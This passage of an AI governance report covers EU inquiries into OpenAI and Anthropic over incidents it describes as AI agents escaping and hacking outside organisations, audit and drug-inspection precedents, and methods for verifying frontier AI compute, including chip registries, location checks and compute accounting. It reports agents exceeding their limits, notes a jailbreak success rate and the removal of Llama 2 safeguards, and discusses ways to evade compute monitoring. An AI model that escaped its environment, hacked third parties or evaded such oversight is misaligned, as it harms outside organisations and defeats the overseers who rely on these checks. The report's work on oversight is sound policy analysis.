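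In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a summit in Dublin about the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

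In a November interview in Lisbon, covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests. She said that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about incidents to October, so there may have been two rounds.

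Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even the market state with the strongest powers therefore had to ask the developers how many incidents there had been.

It is still unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a laboratory test, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into testing in real-world conditions.

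Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument may be stronger, because it depends on the company's precautions rather than on where the agent ended up. It would also allow the Commission to act before a model escapes.

According to the same sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies soon, but the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a breach, a fine or an evaluation of a model under Article 92.

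A first case could take about two years, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after the case began. Christoph adds that the platform team was larger and had experience from competition cases. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so customers would probably have moved on to newer ones before a two-year case ended.

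### American audit inspections in China

The United States has used access to its markets as leverage to inspect companies abroad, with some success. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board inspect auditors there, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

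In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In September 2022, 262 Chinese companies worth about $775 billion were listed on the main American exchanges, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

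In August 2022, China agreed to inspections in which the board could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. The board sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks and announced in December that it had obtained full access. Inspectors reviewed eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found that in seven the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board said that such high deficiency rates were not unusual in a first inspection. In 2023 it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million.

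The threat was credible partly because the law made it automatic, so no official had to decide during a trade dispute whether to expel Alibaba from New York. But China could still keep its most sensitive companies out of the board's reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. As of mid-2025 the board had not withdrawn its finding that it had full access, but it can withdraw it if China obstructs the board again.

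### American drug inspections abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans. It cannot force a factory in India to admit its inspectors, but under a 2012 law a drug counts as adulterated if the factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA can then stop the drug at the border.

According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA for years gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections, while it usually inspected American factories unannounced. A factory with weeks to prepare can clean its equipment and rewrite its records. In a trial in India in 2014 and 2015, inspectors came with little or no notice. Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60 percent. The FDA never formally evaluated the trial, and it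 may have chosen factories it already suspected.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would do more unannounced inspections abroad. It said its inspectors had found serious problems more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign firms had advance notice. But staff shortages limit how many inspections it can do. The GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had done 36 percent fewer drug inspections in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2019.

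Dependence on the product also weakens the threat of an import ban. In late 2022, inspectors found shredded quality records at a factory in India owned by Intas, which supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Intas stopped production, hospitals ran short, and the United States had to import cisplatin from a Chinese company. ProPublica found in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from bans on the factories that made them, mainly to avoid shortages. A state whose hospitals and tax office rely on one AI model would also find it hard to ban. It could make its threat more credible by keeping a second supplier ready.

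### Can a small market threaten exclusion?

Both precedents involve the United States, whose markets few companies can afford to lose. A smaller country's leverage depends on how much its request would cost the developer. A developer that earns $30 million a year there would probably spend $100,000 on a report to keep that income, but it would not spend $200 million retraining its model. It might also refuse a cheap request if it expected fifty other countries to make the same one.

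Several governments have already blocked AI services:

| State and service | What happened |
|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Service stopped for about four weeks. OpenAI added an age check in Italy and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | The company replied that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered a block. |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | New downloads stopped in February and resumed in April, after the company revised its privacy policies. |
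| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Both countries blocked the service over sexualised images of real people and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised new safeguards. |

These cases show that even a middle-sized market can win changes quickly. But the changes required little of the developers, and in Grok's case regulators in Europe and California were also pressing for them. None of the governments demanded training records or access to an unreleased model, so the cases are weak evidence of whether a small state could obtain them.

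The policy analyst Anton Leicht is sceptical that these states can constrain frontier developers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier technology rules spread abroad while few politicians were paying attention, but AI now gets a lot of attention. Leicht adds that countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption from AI but receive few of the gains, so their position is getting worse. He concludes that they should concentrate on how people and companies use AI models.

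The EU's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, and it used them within a month. This weakens the argument about delay, even though the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The argument about political fragility is harder to settle until the Commission fines an American developer or visibly backs down.

Schwab and colleagues accept that these states cannot write treaties that bind the leading developers, but think they can in the meantime build the institutions any later agreement would need and close gaps in their own laws. Other researchers they cite expect voluntary commitments to gradually become common tests and standards that work much like regulation. Chatham House is less optimistic and thinks meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis and where there are already institutions to build on. If so, Schwab and colleagues' advice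 to build them early still makes sense.

The blocks partly support Leicht, since they all concerned how companies offered a model to the public. But a state that regulates only use still has to know what the model can do. A ministry deciding whether to let a model handle medical records, for example, needs test results it can trust. Small states would have more leverage over developers if they made the same request together, because answering it once would protect the developer's sales in all of them.

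### One model, different paperwork

A rule in one large market may change a model for users everywhere, or only the documents that come with it. Schwab and colleagues explain why AI might differ from data protection in this respect. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to run ones with weaker protections elsewhere. With AI, the expensive part is building the model, while extra paperwork for Europe costs comparatively little.

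Frontier models may be an exception, because reducing some risks could require changes to the model itself. Even on this sceptical view, European rules could shape those models if the EU specified the rules early enough. Iradukunda replies that the EU's code already works at the level of the model. This argument is strongest for safety training, which a developer builds in once, and weaker for filters that check users' requests, which a company can easily switch on in one country and off in another.

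Developers sometimes choose a third option and withhold the product. The licence for Llama 4 denies its image-reading models to companies based in the EU and people who live there. After the Grok scandal, X said it would stop all users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but would block some other image generation only where it was illegal.

If the EU does not share developers' safety reports, another state could ask the developers for copies. The EU's confidentiality rules bind the Commission and its experts, but a developer can give its own documents to anyone. Kenya, for example, could require any developer selling there to hand over the safety reports it has already given to the Commission. This would take the developer almost no extra work, although it might object that Kenya could not keep the reports confidential. Kenya would also benefit from the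 EU's fines for false statements, because any false statement in its copy would also have been made to the Commission.

### Why open-weight models escape

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are in one respect the easiest for a market state to check. Officials can run them on their own computers, examine their internals and repeat tests without the developer's knowledge. In September 2025 the American testing centre, now called CAISI, published an evaluation of downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but other researchers could check the results by testing the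 same weights.

The state has much less control once people have downloaded the model. It can tell local companies to stop offering the model, but it can't recall the downloaded copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to a Llama 2 model for less than $200. A state that tests the original version therefore learns little about the versions in circulation, and the developer may not know who is running them.

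Arab48 points out that an open licence does not exempt a developer from the EU's rules for the most advanced models. The Commission can still fine the company for skipping an evaluation, which may deter it from skipping another. But to stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, someone has to check it before release, when usually only the developer and its home state can access it.

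## What could technical monitoring verify without trusting the host state?

A market state can test a model that people there already use, but it cannot see what a developer is training in a data centre abroad. The compute-host state could inspect the data centre, but it may have few inspectors or a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Technical monitoring would let outsiders check some of what happens there directly from the chips and buildings.

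Outsiders can monitor AI development without trusting the host state, but they usually need its permission. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) separates unilateral methods, such as satellite images, from cooperative ones, in which the host state admits inspectors or equipment. Unilateral methods show roughly how much computing and electricity capacity a state is building, but they do not reliably show what the computers are used for. To learn that, the verifier needs people or devices on site, and a way to tell whether the host has tampered with the devices.

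### Why start with chips?

Chips are easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace, because chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each sensitive item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

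Large training runs also need a lot of electricity. BLOOM, an earlier language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, as many ordinary industrial buildings do. Belfield thought the largest run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much and about the output of the largest nuclear power plants. A developer could hide a run of BLOOM's size in a warehouse, but not one that needs 5 gigawatts. This argument depends on frontier models continuing to need more computing and developers continuing to concentrate it in a few places.

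### Where are the chips?

A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Belfield would start with a registry, add random audits of the chain of custody, and build security features into the chips later. Ansari rates a registry as feasible in the near term.

Establishing the starting inventory of chips may be the hardest part. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors first count the chips in declared data centres, then install security cameras to make sure none leave. This requires entry to the buildings but no new technology.

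Remote location checks could replace some of those visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. A chip 4,500 kilometres away, roughly the distance to Beijing, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network could also cause it.

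Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne (2024) that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the check locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the American bill

Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, has begun to require location checks from some customers. Its Fleet Intelligence software started as an optional tool for managing data centres. According to Nvidia, operators install a small program on their servers that sends data about the hardware to a cloud service. The company estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. The software can only monitor chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled one (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software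 that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing on Nvidia's chips) outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. For comparison, by May the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

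Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. It also plans physical checks at customers' sites, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm the hardware as genuine for only the newest two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

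With this system, a verifier relies less on the host state and more on Nvidia and the customer that installs the software. The system's announced purpose is to support audits by the US Commerce Department. Regulators in other countries would have to ask the operator, Nvidia or the US government for the data.

Even an accurate count of chips does not show who is using them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted all its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November the Commerce Department put it on a list of companies subject to export restrictions. A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. To enforce that rule, officials need to know who the customers are as well as where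 the chips are.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the first version of the bill, would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Two months later, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed on-site audits or certificates from an American company instead.

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says this version did not require companies to add tracking technology. The bill's supporters, in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, described it as requiring location verification. Both could be right if an audit counts as verifying a location.

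A bill before the US Congress would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it was not yet law. How useful it is for verification will depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts, because an operator's certificate is much weaker evidence than an unannounced count.

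### Are there undeclared data centres?

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors can compare the number of chips they find with the total in suppliers' records.

In a hypothetical country, suppliers have delivered 500,000 chips. Inspectors count 470,000 in declared data centres, and operators can prove that they scrapped 20,000. The other 10,000 could be in storage, abroad or in a secret data centre. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing chips would together need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have some time to find them. If the agreement banned runs above 10²⁵ operations, the missing chips could exceed that limit after about 29 days.

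These records do not cover chips made by suppliers outside the system. China makes some of its own chips, so a global registry would need Huawei's cooperation as well as Nvidia's.

Other evidence can suggest where to look. Ansari notes that infrared images can show heat from an undeclared data centre, and that electricity use can reveal large groups of chips. Neither kind of evidence can distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

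Inspectors could resolve many of these doubts by entering the building and counting the chips. Ansari considers inspections usable now, but they need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The host state could also turn inspectors away, especially if the building is on a military base. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to build AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that admitting inspectors later would expose fewer secrets.

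### What did the chips compute?

Cloud providers' records can reveal whether a customer is training AI, as well as how many chip-hours it uses. Ansari reports that software trained on power, network and chip-usage data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers have not systematically tested this software against operators who try to disguise their work.

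In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run without watching all of it. As Ansari describes the method, it combines records from the chips with later checks by inspectors:

1. Software on the chip periodically saves a copy of the model's weights and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change.
2. The chip stores the fingerprints or sends them to a server that the verifier trusts.
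3. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine their logs.
4. The developer provides a record of the training run that should explain the logs.
5. On a group of computers that both sides trust, inspectors re-run parts of the training and check that one saved copy leads to the next.

Large runs use many chips, so even a small random sample is likely to include one that took part.

Re-running the work takes more computing power. At the chip speed above, repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 29 days. The method also needs a reliable way to show that the training record is genuine, which Shavit left to future research. Belfield describes a simpler check, also attributed to Shavit, in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be doing undeclared work.

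Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre accounts for its chips' time and inspectors check whether the unexplained hours are enough for a violation. At the same chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can verify what the chips did for 60 million of those hours, the remaining 48 million are too few for such a run. But if another site has 30 million unverified hours, the two sites could complete the run together. Inspectors therefore need to combine figures across sites, including those in different countries.

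Another option is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions efficiently but would be poorly suited to large-scale training. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the developer's code. Ansari is less confident that this would keep working, because newer training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

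Chip makers could eventually build tamper-resistant counters into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the new chips to become common enough. A programme started in 2026 would thus become useful between about 2032 and 2034.

### Did the developer follow a safety procedure?

Compute accounting does little to verify that a developer has run a safety test, because such a test uses so little computing. A test that occupied 200 chips for three days would use 14,400 chip-hours, or about 0.01 percent of the total at the data centre above, so inspectors could not tell from the total whether the developer had run it.

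Other tools could help verify compliance with a testing rule. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. This would let the developer keep its model secret and the verifier keep its test secret. If the same technology identified the model that customers use, a market state could check that the developer had tested it. However, existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and a genuine result from a badly designed test would still have little value.

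Chips do not record whether testers tried hard enough, whether managers ignored a bad result, or whether someone decided not to report an incident. Technical monitoring could therefore help the fifty-two governments in the earlier example verify their testing rule, but it would hardly help them verify their incident-reporting rule.

For conduct of this kind, verifiers depend mainly on whistleblowers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval. A government could offer similar rewards for reports of falsified safety tests.

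### How ready are these methods?

Four studies differ somewhat on this question. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, another uses external taps on the connections between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

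A complete version of each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to be vulnerable until research makes substantial progress. Governments could set up the other three sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. These three may also fail at the same time, because a host state that frightens employees would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

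Harack and colleagues focus on protecting secrets during verification. They propose a neutral data centre that the states involved would build and guard together. The developer's data centre would produce fingerprints of its code and data as it ran. Later, the developer would send the encrypted originals to the neutral data centre. Computers there would check them against the fingerprints, run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

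Either chips with existing security features or new devices in the network could produce the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could with five years of serious effort. They think the network devices might take only months to design and install.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They thought one type of secure device could probably be ready for existing chips within about two years of work starting. Until then, they would rely on physical access. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters, were among the least mature.

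The estimates differ partly because building a device takes less time than making it secure against a hostile state. The studies are not fully independent: Scher contributed to Harack's report, as did Miles Brundage, a co-author of Baker's paper. According to all the studies, inspectors could start work long before the more ambitious technology is ready.

The table mostly follows Ansari's ratings.

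| Method | Readiness | Access needed | Who must cooperate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near term | Sales and shipping records | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Smuggled chips and suppliers outside the system |
| Remote location check | Near term; some commercial use | Software on servers or chips | Chip maker and operator | Who uses the chip and why |
| Satellite and heat images | Usable now | None on the ground | Nobody in the host state | Small sites and the purpose of the computing |
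| Data centre inspection | Usable now | Entry to the building | Host state and operator | Undeclared sites and activity between visits |
| Cloud usage records | Usable now with willing providers | Billing, power and network data | Cloud providers | Private data centres and disguised work |
| Re-running sampled training | Needs research | Logs, data and code on trusted computers | Developer, operator and chip maker | Runs on chips that keep no logs |
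| Network taps and sensors | Needs research | Devices inside the data centre | Host state and operator | Sites without the devices |
| On-chip counters | Needs research; years to spread | New chip designs | Chip makers | Older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Protected contact with staff | Employees, and a state that protects them | Anything staff do not know or will not reveal |

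### One judgement about a whole state

Roughly once a year, the IAEA judges whether a state is keeping its nuclear commitments, using the state's declarations, inspection results and open sources. Krawec explains that in this process, called state evaluation, other states can also volunteer information, and each open-source analyst monitors a set of countries.

Krawec compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. She rated voluntary reports from developers, for example on their computing use, as more feasible than compulsory hardware lists but less feasible than a public database of open sources, because companies have to agree to provide the reports.

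Suppose a government declares 60,000 advanced chips and inspectors find 59,600 of them at its declared sites, a gap small enough to be a counting error. But exporting countries report selling it 85,000, and a local newspaper mentions a new 40-megawatt power connection to an undeclared building. The buyers may have resold the other chips, and the building may be a factory, but together these facts justify asking for a visit.

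AI evaluators would also have to follow companies across borders. A developer's home state could have a perfect record because the developer trains its models in two other countries, so an evaluation of the home state would need evidence from both hosts. Part of the evaluation would have to stay confidential, because states and companies would be reluctant to supply detailed hardware lists that their rivals could read.

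### Secrecy, control and cheaper training

Monitoring can expose a developer's methods or a government's military plans. Baker and colleagues would limit it to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so most users would not be monitored. The neutral data centre would reduce the risk further, but governments would have to pay for it and believe that nobody could steal what went into it.

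Some proposals go beyond monitoring and would make chips slow down or stop unless an authority renewed their licences. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down computing in another country. Ansari expects many states to reject this, even if it became technically possible. One response is to require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

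Ansari argues that security devices do not have to be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A state with a specialist laboratory may be able to alter a chip, but altering thousands would be impractical. A flaw inserted during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

More efficient training would weaken even accurate monitoring. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take a quarter as many in two years. The 48 million unverified chip-hours in the earlier example would then be enough to train it twice. Governments could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to examine many more ordinary projects.

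Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, according to research Ansari cites. A model can also perform better if it uses more computing for each answer. A monitoring system designed to find huge training runs would miss both kinds of improvement.

Chip production may not stay concentrated among a few suppliers. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and Ansari warns that the present concentration could last about as long as on-chip monitoring takes to develop and spread. States that want counters in every advanced chip would then have to persuade many more manufacturers to install them.
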